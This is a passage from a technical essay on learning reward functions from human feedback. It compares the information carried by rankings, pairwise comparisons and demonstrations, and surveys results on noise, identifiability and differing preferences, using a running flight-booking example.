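A ranking of five contains ten pairs but gives only as much information as 5.4 independent pairs, because its pairs share the same noise. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) includes the same factor in a more general bound for many people who each rank some of the items. The paper also considers an oracle that reveals the noisy scores behind each ranking. The oracle would provide 1 unit of information on this scale, so a ranking of ten provides 79 percent of the information that the scores would.

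Naming the best option tells a learner much less, and however many options there are, it tells less than comparisons of two random pairs. This agrees with *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, which proves that a learner needs about as many answers when people name the best of k items as when they compare two. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies the search for a nearly best item. If people rank their top m items instead of naming one, its lower bound on the number of answers needed falls by a factor of m. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) similarly finds that losses during learning shrink with the length of the ranking but not with the number of items on offer. So showing people more options helps little unless they also rank more of them.

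The figures in the table apply when the options are equally good, Plackett-Luce is correct and β doesn't change with the number of options. Information is proportional to β², so someone half as consistent has to give four times as many answers to provide the same information.

Unequal rewards can change the comparison a lot. For Alice's three flights, with β = 1 and n = 3, the Fisher information about n is 0.04 for a purchase, 0.20 for a comparison of the two rejected flights and 0.23 for a full ranking. To estimate n with a standard error of 50 cents, a learner would need about 90 purchases, 20 comparisons or 17 rankings. Compared with the case of three equal options, a ranking has a larger advantage over a purchase, because Alice usually buys the nonstop whatever n is, and a smaller advantage over a single comparison, because the learner chose an informative pair.

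### Do longer rankings help a learner?

These calculations suggest that longer rankings should reduce the number of questions, but for several years the proven error bounds for learning algorithms got worse as rankings got longer. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list earlier bounds that grow with K² or K³, where K is the number of options ranked. Moving from pairs to rankings of five would make those bounds about 6 or 16 times larger. The bounds were too loose, since a learner can always ignore part of a ranking.

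Lee and colleagues proved a bound that improves with K. Their learner receives a series of prompts, each with N possible answers, and assumes a linear reward with d weights. For each prompt, their algorithm, M-AUPO, does the following:

1. It finds the pair of answers whose comparison should tell it most about the weights it is unsure of.
2. It adds further answers one at a time, up to K, as long as the average uncertainty in the set doesn't fall.
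3. A person ranks the set, and the algorithm adjusts its estimate of the weights, using either the full Plackett-Luce likelihood or all the pairs.

After T rounds, it chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The average true reward it loses by doing this is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}\right)$$

plus a term that shrinks faster. Here |Sₜ| is the number of answers in round t, and the notation Õ hides constants and logarithms. If every set has K answers, this becomes d/√(KT). Rankings of ten therefore need a fifth as many rounds as pairs for the same bound.

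The researchers also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than d/(K√T), which is a factor of √K below the rate they achieved. The Fisher calculation suggests that the best possible rate is closer to the achieved one. A ranking of K random options carries K − H_K times as much information about the weights as one unit of feature variance does. Error shrinks as one over the square root of information, so for long rankings it should fall roughly as 1/√K.

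The faster-shrinking term makes the guarantee much less useful in practice. With the full likelihood, this term is d²K⁴e^{6B}/T, where B limits the size of the weights. For five weights, rankings of five options and B = 1, it remains the larger term until about 8 trillion rounds, ignoring hidden constants. Splitting the rankings into pairs removes the factor K⁴ and reduces this to about 20 million rounds.

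The experiments are more encouraging. In a simulation with five features and 100 possible answers, the loss after 200 rounds fell as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5, M-AUPO's loss was 0.04 using the full likelihood and 0.02 using pairs, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for the next best method. Longer rankings also helped on two datasets of real questions and answers, TREC-DL and NECTAR. But a reward model ranked the answers in those tests, without the fatigue or confusion a person might have when ranking seven answers instead of two. The results support the theory under its own assumptions, but they don't show that people can supply rankings of the same quality.

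### When people are very noisy

A demonstration can convey by far the most information, but a person has to produce it, often with awkward controls. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied how the value of an answer changes with β. They simulated people in grid-worlds who gave demonstrations, compared trajectories or stopped a robot partway through its path. For each type of answer, the learner calculated the information gain of the best available question.

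Demonstrations had the largest gain when β was high, but comparisons did when β was low, even though the simulated people were equally rational when giving either kind of feedback. A demonstrator chooses from many more options, but at low β the choice is almost random and usually uninformative. With comparisons, the learner can select two options that matter.

For example, suppose there are ten options and two equally likely rewards. One reward gives 1 to the first option, the other gives 1 to the second, and each gives 0 to every other option. With β = 1, a choice from all ten options gives an expected 0.05 bits of information about the reward, while a choice between the first two gives 0.16. With β = 5, the figures are 0.89 and 0.94, so the extra options hardly matter. With many possible rewards instead of two, a reliable choice from all ten could give more than 1 bit, which is the most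 a comparison can give.

The learner also has to estimate β, and if its estimate β̂ is too high, a single mistake by the person can leave it almost certain of the wrong reward. When a person chooses an option whose true reward is lower than the best by Δ, the likelihood of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ). Suppose Alice mistakenly ranks the 6-dollar flight above the 8-dollar one. The learner's belief in n = 3 falls from 50 to 23 percent with β̂ = 1, and to below 1 percent with β̂ = 5. Underestimating β mostly slows the learner down. If Alice answers correctly, belief in n = 3 rises to only 58 percent with β̂ = 0.2, compared with 86 percent with β̂ = 1.

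Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is unknown, and their simulations support this. But one of their arguments for it is flawed. They claim that if a person chooses perfectly, the true reward fits the choice at least as well as any other reward, whatever β̂ is. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Alice's purchase of the nonstop is a counterexample, because n = 0 fits it better than the true n = 3 for every β̂ above 0.

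A better solution is to measure β. The researchers gave simulated people known rewards, fitted β̂ to their answers, and then used it to infer an unknown reward. The fitted value did almost as well as the true one and much better than the usual default of 1 when the answers were very noisy. It also helped when people were short-sighted or gave too much weight to intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen.

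They then tested this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery to make demonstrating hard. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which type of answer to request. Difficult controls are a realistic reason to distrust demonstrations, but a study with seven people and an interface built to cause errors can't show how often that reason applies.

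### Should demonstrations come first?

Many researchers collect demonstrations first and then refine the reward with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) supports this order with a theorem. If the learner receives demonstrations passively but chooses its questions to maximise information gain, asking the questions after the demonstrations provides at least as much information as asking them before.

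The proof splits the total information into two parts:

$$I(w; D, q) = I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D)$$

D is the set of demonstrations and q the answers. The first part doesn't depend on the order. The second is at least as large when the learner has already seen D, because it can then avoid asking about what D has revealed. This argument is convincing for a single question. For a series, it would require the learner to choose all its questions together, but the algorithm chooses them one at a time, and the paper acknowledges that this greedy method has no guarantee of its own.

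In user studies with a robot arm, Bıyık and colleagues found that starting with demonstrations and then asking questions was more efficient than the alternatives they tested. Jeon and colleagues found the same order when they let their learner request either a demonstration or a comparison in 25-by-25 grid-worlds with three features. Demonstrations provided a lot of information at first, but the gains soon levelled off, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

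Ghosal and colleagues criticise the demonstrations-first rule as unreliable, but their results don't contradict the theorem. The theorem compares two orders for the same demonstrations and the same number of questions, and doesn't establish that the demonstrations were worth requesting. If a person can barely control the robot, a learner limited to ten answers may do better to use all ten for comparisons. If the demonstrations already exist, the learner might as well use them first, provided it doesn't overestimate how good they are. Even random trajectories can be useful if someone ranks them correctly, as the Bayesian REX experiment showed.

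### Which choices people find revealing

People make similar inferences about each other, and their judgements are close to the Boltzmann model's. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), Jern, Lucas and Kemp showed 85 students 47 choices, either between bags of sweets or between sets of electric shocks. Every chosen option included an item X. The students ordered the choices by how strongly each one suggested a preference for X or, for shocks, a tolerance of it.

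The researchers predicted how the students would order the choices by applying Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann-rational chooser, with no parameters fitted to the students' answers. The rank correlation with the average human order was 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The most revealing choice was taking sweet X alone over a bag of four others. Taking a bag of four sweets that included X over a bag with one sweet revealed very little, since most people would do that. Choices in which every bag contained X ranked near the bottom.

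Simpler rules did worse. Ordering the choices by their probability if X were the favourite gave a correlation of −0.51 for sweets, because this favours choices almost anyone would make. Ordering them by how surprising they were gave 0.74. A choice can be surprising without revealing anything about X, for example when someone picks one of four bags that all contain X.

In a second experiment, 160 online participants compared pairs of choices. In one pair, Lee took a bag containing X and another sweet, and gave up two bags of two sweets each. Rachel took a bag containing only X, and gave up two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more sweets, but Rachel's choice left less doubt about which sweet she wanted. Participants judged Rachel's choice to be slightly stronger evidence of a preference for X, as the model predicted.

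A third experiment, with 30 people, tested whether participants expect others to choose perfectly. If they did, seeing someone make the same choice several times would add nothing to seeing it once. Participants thought repeated choices were stronger evidence of a preference, so they seem to allow for noise or hidden reasons.

Jern and colleagues studied observers rather than people answering a learner's questions, but the results suggest that people can recognise an informative choice, which could help them decide what to demonstrate. The model was less successful for shocks, where a single feature, such as the number of shocks taken, predicted the answers of 21 out of 39 participants at least as well as the model did. People may therefore be worse at judging what a choice between bad options reveals, which are often the options a learner needs to ask about.

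### Time and effort

An answer that carries five times as much information but takes ten times as long provides less information per minute. For five options, the equal-reward figures can be compared with the effort of answering, measured either by the number of options a person has to look at or by the number of comparisons they have to make in their head. Sorting five options takes at most seven comparisons, and finding the best takes four.

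| Answer | Information | Per option viewed | Per comparison made |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Best of 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Full ranking of 5 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

A ranking is about twice as efficient as separate pairs if the person spends most of the time watching videos of a robot. Separate pairs are slightly better if the videos are short and the decisions are hard. Naming only the best option is the least efficient in both cases, because the person does much of the work of ranking but the learner uses only the top choice.

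Rankings can also lose their advantage if ranking five options makes people less consistent. If β falls by about a third, from 1 to 0.68, a ranking provides no more information per option viewed than separate pairs do. A drop that large seems quite possible for long or complicated trajectories.

A learner can also build a ranking gradually. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* constructs a ranked list of trajectories from simple questions about whether one trajectory is better than, worse than or about the same as another. The finished list contains many comparisons that nobody made directly. Unlike a ranking produced in one sitting, it depends on earlier answers being right, because a trajectory misplaced early on can cause later ones to be misplaced too.

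Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from each question's expected information gain, and prove that their learner should stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. Suppose the penalty for Alice is 0.2 bits. Comparing the two rejected flights has an expected gain of 0.30 bits, so the learner asks. If she prefers the daytime flight, an equivalent second question would have an expected gain of only 0.14 bits, so the learner stops. The theorem doesn't specify how to convert someone's time or annoyance into bits, so this has to be judged separately. That judgement should depend on how much regret the remaining uncertainty could cause.

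*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also accounts for the probability that a person will answer in the requested format. A demonstration might be the most informative answer, but the learner gets nothing if the person ignores the request. Ghosal and colleagues left out such factors, so they evaluate demonstrations against comparisons per answer, not per minute.

The kind of feedback people prefer to give varies with the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a study in which people usually preferred to re-rank a robot's trajectories when there were many possible actions, but preferred to make small improvements to a trajectory when the task was complex. Jeon and colleagues point out that when people can choose which kind of feedback to give, their choice is also evidence of their preferences. If someone switches a robot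 off instead of correcting it, that suggests stopping it was more urgent than making a small adjustment.

The time an answer takes may also be informative. In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, observers watched people decide how to divide money and could estimate their preferences without seeing what they chose. If Alice takes a long time to rank one flight above another, she may consider them almost equal. A learner could use her response time to estimate the strength of her preference as well as its direction, with no extra effort from her.

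## What unlimited data can and cannot identify

Even if a learner could watch Alice buy flights or ask her to compare them forever, it wouldn't find out everything about her reward function. What it missed would depend on the kind of data it collected. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains unknown for one person with one fixed reward function.

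No amount of data can distinguish two reward functions that would lead Alice to give the same answers equally often. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because a learner that only needs the best policy in the current environment can tolerate any change to the reward function that leaves the best policies the same.

### Potential shaping

One such change is potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a:

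$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential must be zero wherever a trajectory ends. Along a trajectory, the formula adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so only the starting state's potential affects the total.

Alice's 8-dollar daytime flight has one stop and a total reward of −13. Suppose the first leg has a reward of −4 and the second has a reward of −9. We give the stopover airport a potential of 6 and everywhere else a potential of 0, and ignore discounting.

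| Part of the trip | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to the stopover | −4 | 2 |
| Stopover to the destination | −9 | −15 |
| Whole one-stop trip | −13 | −13 |
| 7-dollar nonstop | −10 | −10 |

Under the shaped reward, Alice enjoys the first leg and hates the second. But every complete trip from home has the same total reward as it does under the true reward, so she would book the same flights and rank them in the same order. The learner could tell the two rewards apart by asking whether she would rather fly only the first leg or stay at home, which has a reward of 0. She would stay at home under the true reward and fly under the shaped one.

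Suppose Alice sometimes leaves from a second city, and we give that starting point a potential of 6. Every trip from there loses 6, so her choices among those trips don't change. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal the shift, but a comparison between trips from the two cities can. A learner that compares complete trips can detect any shaping except the kind that gives every starting point the same potential.

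### What each kind of data leaves open

If an action can lead to several next states, a learner may also be unable to tell how the reward depends on which one occurs. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution when reward moves between the possible next states but the average reward for each action stays the same. This table gives their main results, assuming that the learner knows β when choices are noisy.

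| Unlimited data | Changes the learner can't detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noiseless ordering of complete trajectories | At least: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, shaping with equal potentials at every start, and changing rewards for unreachable steps |
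| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials at every start, and changing rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of trajectories | Changing rewards for impossible steps |

The first row leaves the most room. The exact condition is that there is some function Ψ, which acts as a new value for each state, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

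for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. We can choose any values for Ψ, make the optimal actions earn exactly those values, and let every other action fall short by as much or as little as we like. This is why Castro and colleagues could make a rejected action as bad as they liked without changing what the expert did. Trajectories from an optimal expert reveal even less, because they show only the best actions in the states that the expert visits.

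This freedom disappears if the person is Boltzmann-rational. Such a person chooses each action with a probability that depends on how far its value falls short of the best action's, where both values assume optimal behaviour afterwards. With unlimited data, the learner can calculate every shortfall from how often the person makes each mistake.

The result for noiseless orderings of complete trajectories is incomplete because Skalse and colleagues didn't prove that the three listed changes are the only ones. For noiseless orderings of parts of trajectories, the answer depends on the environment. In some environments, the learner can determine the rewards of all possible steps except their overall scale. In others, it can determine only the order of the single-step rewards and which are positive, zero or negative. This variation makes sense because comparisons of longer sequences can limit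 the ratios between rewards. For example, if Alice would rather have one long delay than three short ones, the long delay is less than three times as bad as a short one, ignoring discounting.

### How mistakes reveal size

According to these results, noisy comparisons can identify more than noiseless ones. Alice's error-free ranking of the two rejected flights showed only that n, her dislike of night flights in dollars, is above 2. If she follows the Bradley-Terry model instead, the learner can estimate the probability p that she prefers the 8-dollar daytime flight to the 6-dollar red-eye and solve for the difference in reward:

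$$r(a) - r(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 1 and p = 0.73, the difference is 1. The daytime flight's advantage is n − 2, so n is 3.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people made the same number of mistakes whatever the difference in reward, the learner could not infer the size of that difference from their mistakes. The learner also needs to know β.

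Large differences are also hard to measure in practice. If one option is better by 20 and β = 1, a person picks the worse one about once in 500 million comparisons. If there are options in between, the learner could instead compare each of the two with those and add up the smaller differences.

### How risky choices reveal size

People who never make mistakes can still reveal how strong their preferences are through choices that involve risk. Skalse and colleagues show that perfect choices between lotteries over trajectories identify the reward up to a positive multiple, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps. In the earlier crash example, accepting a 10 percent risk of crashing would show that the crash is less than 9 times as bad as the good outcome is good, which the ranking alone couldn't show.

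*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies the same effect when a learner can only observe decisions. Its main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The doctor minimises expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

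If every diagnosis is certain, all doctors make the same decisions whatever their value of c. The researchers proved that for any algorithm there is then some c that it gets wrong at least half the time, however many decisions it sees. If some patients have probabilities just above and just below c, the learner can find the point where the doctor starts treating. To estimate c within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

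$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c measures how common probabilities near c are. If all probabilities are equally common, p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to estimate c within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If cases near c are a tenth as common, the learner needs ten times as many decisions. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

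The method can allow for some kinds of poor judgement. If the doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate, and the learner knows this, the same formula applies with probabilities based on those two measurements. If the learner doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, it can still identify c under an extra smoothness condition, but the number of decisions in the guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

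These results require the learner to know the true probabilities and the doctor to minimise expected loss. They apply to a single trade-off between two kinds of mistake, although Laidlaw and Russell expect uncertainty to help the learner in longer tasks too.

### What matters when the environment changes

Skalse and colleagues find that most of these kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected them, so much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless there. The exception is noiseless comparisons, because an ordering may not determine which risks are worth taking.

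Potential shaping remains harmless in most cases when the environment changes, because it preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities as long as the discount factor stays the same. But it can change the optimal policies if trips start ending in a new place where the potential isn't zero. Suppose a strike now ends every one-stop trip at the stopover. A learner using the shaped reward above would value that trip at 2 and send Alice on it, though its true reward is −4 and she would rather stay at home.

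Redistribution is much more dangerous. Suppose Alice often books a flight with a tight connection and makes the connection 90 percent of the time. The table compares her true reward with another that would lead to the same bookings.

| | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the connection | −5 | −11 |
| Misses it and is stranded | −55 | −1 |
| Average with a 10 percent risk | −10 | −10 |
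| Average with a 50 percent risk | −30 | −6 |

Under the alternative reward, Alice would rather be stranded than arrive on time. The learner can't tell from her bookings which reward is hers, because both have the same average at the original risk. When a new timetable raises the risk to 50 percent, the learner may book her the flight instead of a nonstop worth −10, leaving her 20 worse off.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the data can't detect redistribution, then the expected reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed, even slightly, is unconstrained. For any value we choose, some reward function that the data can't distinguish from the original gives the action that expected reward. The result holds only if rewards can depend on the next state, not just on the current state and action.

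Comparisons of completed trips solve this problem. If Alice compares a trip on which she made the connection with one on which she missed it, she is judging what happened, not the average result of a booking. Unlimited noisy comparisons of complete trajectories rule out redistribution for every step that was reachable in the original environment, which is a clear advantage over demonstrations. They still do not determine the rewards for unreachable steps, so the learner has no basis for judging those steps if a new route makes them possible.

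### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

The portal experiment described earlier came from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, where each demonstrator k has a limit ε_k on how far they may fall short of the best. A reward function is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit:

$$\max_{d} \; r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k$$

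Here d_k is how often demonstrator k takes each action in each state, and the maximum is over all possible behaviour. Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rest.

The paper measures error as the largest amount by which the truly best behaviour could fall short under any feasible reward. One theorem shows that this error is small if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average limit. Another requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed their limit if that reward were true. This condition can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but the limits must be tight, because a generous limit would leave a wrong reward feasible.

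The need for tight limits is consistent with a result from Laidlaw and Russell, who show that even unlimited decisions don't identify a decision maker's exact trade-off if we know only that their expected loss is close to the minimum. The feasible-set method relies on many different demonstrators and aims only to match what an optimal demonstrator would reveal, which may still leave the order of the rejected options undetermined. A constant reward also remains feasible, so the method selects the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy.

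The paper also proves that the error of a ranking-based method like T-REX can stay above a fixed amount in examples where the feasible-set method's guaranteed error is as small as we like. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, and the experiments omit the ranking-based method. The researchers report that it performed worse, and say that their setting didn't provide the strict ordering it needs.

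They compared their method with one that fits a noisy choice model to all the demonstrations. In the grid-world with 20 portals, adding demonstrators who each knew one more portal than the last reduced their method's error from 0.428 to 0.002. The other method's error fell from 0.594 to 0.330. In a second test, a small language model learned to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew only one. With all five demonstrators, the learned score ranked the correct answer above an answer with at most one error 75 percent of the time. The other method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

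### When people disagree

All the results so far assume that one person gave the answers, or that the demonstrators share a true reward. Datasets often combine answers from people who want different things, and the learner may not know who gave which answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when preferences are anonymous, even the average reward may be impossible to find. Suppose 32 percent of people prefer option A to option B by 10, the other 68 percent prefer B by 1, and β = 1. A wins about half of the comparisons, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, but its average reward is about 2.5 higher.

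An even split might also mean that people had no preference and answered only because they had to. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a learner can distinguish this from lasting differences between people, and concludes that pairwise data identify only the combined preference.

More pairwise comparisons also don't reveal which options the same people tend to like. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) let each option's utility vary from person to person. The utilities follow a joint normal distribution, and the learner tries to estimate their averages and correlations.

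Suppose travellers choose among three flights. Flights A and B are almost the same, so each traveller values them alike, but C is different and its utility is independent of theirs. All three utilities have a mean of zero and the same spread. A traveller is equally likely to pick either flight when choosing between A and C or between B and C. We assume that travellers break the tie between A and B at random. Choices within every pair therefore split evenly, as they would if all three utilities were independent.

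When all three flights are available, C wins whenever its utility is above the one that A and B share, which happens half the time. A and B get a quarter each. If the utilities were independent, each flight would win a third of the time. More generally, if ρ is the correlation between A and B, C's share is

$$P(C \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

This is 33 percent when ρ is 0, 45 percent when ρ is 0.9 and 50 percent when ρ is 1. The pairs split evenly in all three cases.

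The correlation matters when someone's first choice sells out. If a traveller chose A and the utilities of the two flights rise and fall together, she will want B. If the utilities are independent, she is equally likely to want B or C. A model that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives would always predict from these pairs that B and C are equally likely.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any given set of pairwise frequencies. With three options, for example, the model has two differences between averages and three spreads. The overall scale doesn't affect choices, which leaves four unknowns, but the pairs provide only three frequencies.

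### A third option or a full ranking?

Best-of-three choices solve this problem, but the reason is easy to confuse with the benefit of ranking the losing options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity

$$P(A > C > B) = P(C > B) - P(C \text{ is best of the three})$$

With three options, A, B and C, anyone who prefers C to B either likes C best or ranks A above C. A learner that knows how often people choose each option from every pair and from all three can therefore calculate how common each ranking is, without anyone having to rank the options they didn't choose.

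Best-of-three choices alone may not be enough. The next table adds a third group of travellers, whose choices follow the Plackett-Luce model and who tend to like C more.

| Frequency | All independent | A and B alike | C more popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats A when only those two are offered | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C is the best of three | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C ranks between A and B | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

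The learner can't tell the first two groups apart from choices between pairs, or the last two from best-of-three choices. It can separate all three groups by combining the two kinds of data, or by asking each traveller for a full ranking, which contains both. In this model, adding a third option therefore provides information about the population that pairs can't, and having travellers also rank the two options they didn't choose makes separate questions about pairs unnecessary.

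If one person's choices follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, unlimited pairwise choices determine every difference in reward, and longer answers only reduce the number of questions. But if the person always chooses perfectly from the same set, ranking the options they reject adds information. Population frequencies are also a poor substitute for asking an individual. For example, knowing that the utilities of three flights are independent doesn't help the learner guess which flight a particular traveller likes second best.

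### How much data correlations require

For larger sets of options, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that three-way data are enough to identify all the averages and correlations in their model, up to a common shift and scale. Longer rankings can't identify anything more. They also give an efficient algorithm that estimates every average and covariance within ε with probability at least 1 − δ from a number of three-way rankings proportional to

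$$\frac{n^2}{\epsilon^2\,\gamma^{24}}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\epsilon}$$

Here n is the number of options and γ is the lowest probability of any ordering of any three options. Doubling the number of options or halving the error takes about four times as much data, ignoring logarithms. A lower bound shows that no method can improve much on this scaling, because every pair of options has to appear in enough of the questions.

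The dependence on γ makes the guarantee useless in practice. Three options have six orderings, so γ can be at most 1/6, and even then the factor γ⁻²⁴ is about 5 × 10¹⁸. If A and B are exactly alike, C never ranks between them, so γ is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. The algorithm may need far less data than this, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

The researchers used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two other options the person would prefer. They compared a model with independent utilities to two correlated models, one trained on pairs and the other on best-of-three choices. The table shows the median accuracy in percent.

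| Data | Independent | Correlated, pairs | Correlated, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, strong correlations | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Simulated, random averages and correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix, films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |
| Sushi, the set that every participant ranked | 66 | 65 | 68 |

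In the simulations with equal averages, pairs were almost useless but best-of-three choices were not, as the theory predicts. The results for real preferences are less impressive. Across 16 tests, best-of-three data beat pairs by 1 to 5 points when both models allowed correlations. But in the table, the best-of-three model beat the simpler independent model only on the sushi data, and by only 2 points. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong differences in average popularity, which the independent model can already learn.

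Correlations also affected which options the models chose for a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the independent model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which many of the same people like. The correlated model trained on best-of-three choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which some people love and others hate. More people then found their favourite on the menu.

### Groups with opposite preferences

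A similar result holds when the learner describes options by their features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person has their own weights in a linear reward, and the learner tries to infer how the weights vary across the population. If half of the people have weights w and the other half −w, every comparison splits evenly, so the learner can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone is indifferent between the options.

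Suppose there are flights in the morning, at midday and in the evening. Half of the travellers gain 3 in reward for each step towards the morning, and the other half gain 3 for each step towards the evening. With β = 1, travellers split evenly between any two flights, but when all three are available, only 5 percent choose midday. If nobody cared about the time, a third would choose midday.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that the learner can identify the distribution of weights if each person picks the best of three options. The learner needs infinitely many people and enough variety in the options, but only one choice from each person. The theorem also covers full rankings, though the learner doesn't need them.

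The counterexample for pairs works only if the two groups disagree about everything. If all travellers prefer lower prices, pairs can reveal the split. Suppose half would pay 3 dollars to avoid a night flight and half would pay 3 dollars extra for one. With β = 1, 75 percent of them would choose a night flight that is 3 dollars cheaper than a day flight, compared with 95 percent of travellers who don't care when they fly. The learner could also detect the groups by linking several answers from each person, since someone who prefers midday to the morning would usually also prefer the evening to midday.

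A learner that has detected several groups still needs a way to choose its actions. The algorithm in the same paper alternates between estimating the probability that each person belongs to each group and training a separate language model for each group. A second algorithm then combines these models into one to try to minimise the regret of whichever group does worst.

### Mixtures of rewards

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, applied the idea of groups to robots. They assume that there are M different reward functions, each with its own weights, and that an unknown one produces each ranking. If reward m applies with probability α_m, the probability of a ranking σ is

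$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, P_{\text{PL}}(\sigma \mid w_m)$$

where P_PL is the Plackett-Luce probability. The rewards could belong to different people or to one person at different times, such as a driver who is usually cautious but sometimes in a hurry.

Using an earlier result on such mixtures, the researchers show that unlimited rankings of K options identify the rewards and their probabilities, up to a constant added to each reward, if

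$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

Rankings of six options are therefore enough to identify a mixture of two rewards, and rankings of eight are enough for a mixture of six. This is a sufficient condition, so shorter rankings may also work. It is consistent with the result that three options are enough, because that result relies on a linear reward and a wide range of feature values, while the condition for mixtures allows the options to have any rewards.

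In simulations with two rewards and rankings of six trajectories, a single-reward model did not improve as it received more rankings, while a two-reward model's error fell. Choosing queries by information gain rather than at random took about 35 percent less data to predict rankings equally well for a simulated lunar lander, and 25 percent less for a robot arm.

They then tested the method with people. In the first study, 24 participants ranked lander trajectories after being told either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The learner had no access to the instruction. In the second, 13 pairs of people ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves, according to their own preferences. Choosing queries by information gain again reduced the data needed, by about 35 percent for the lander and 10 percent for the robot.

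The learner had to know the number of rewards in advance, though Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values. Every query in these studies asked for a ranking of six trajectories. The results therefore support the way the method chooses queries, but they don't show whether people could have taught the robot as well by naming only their favourite trajectory.

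## When rankings mislead

All the estimates so far depend on a model of how people rank. When that model is wrong, more rankings can make a learner more confident in the wrong reward. Economists first noticed this problem in the lower ranks, which a learner needs when the best option is unavailable.

### Careless lower ranks

If the Plackett-Luce model is right, researchers can estimate the weights from people's first choices, their top two choices or their full rankings. All three estimates should converge on the same values, with longer rankings converging faster. In practice, the estimates often disagree. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this finding to a 1982 study by Chapman and Staelin. Hausman and Ruud observed in 1987 that the estimated weights often shrink steadily towards zero as researchers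 include lower ranks. The usual explanation is that ranking many options is tiring, and people are less sure about the ones they like less.

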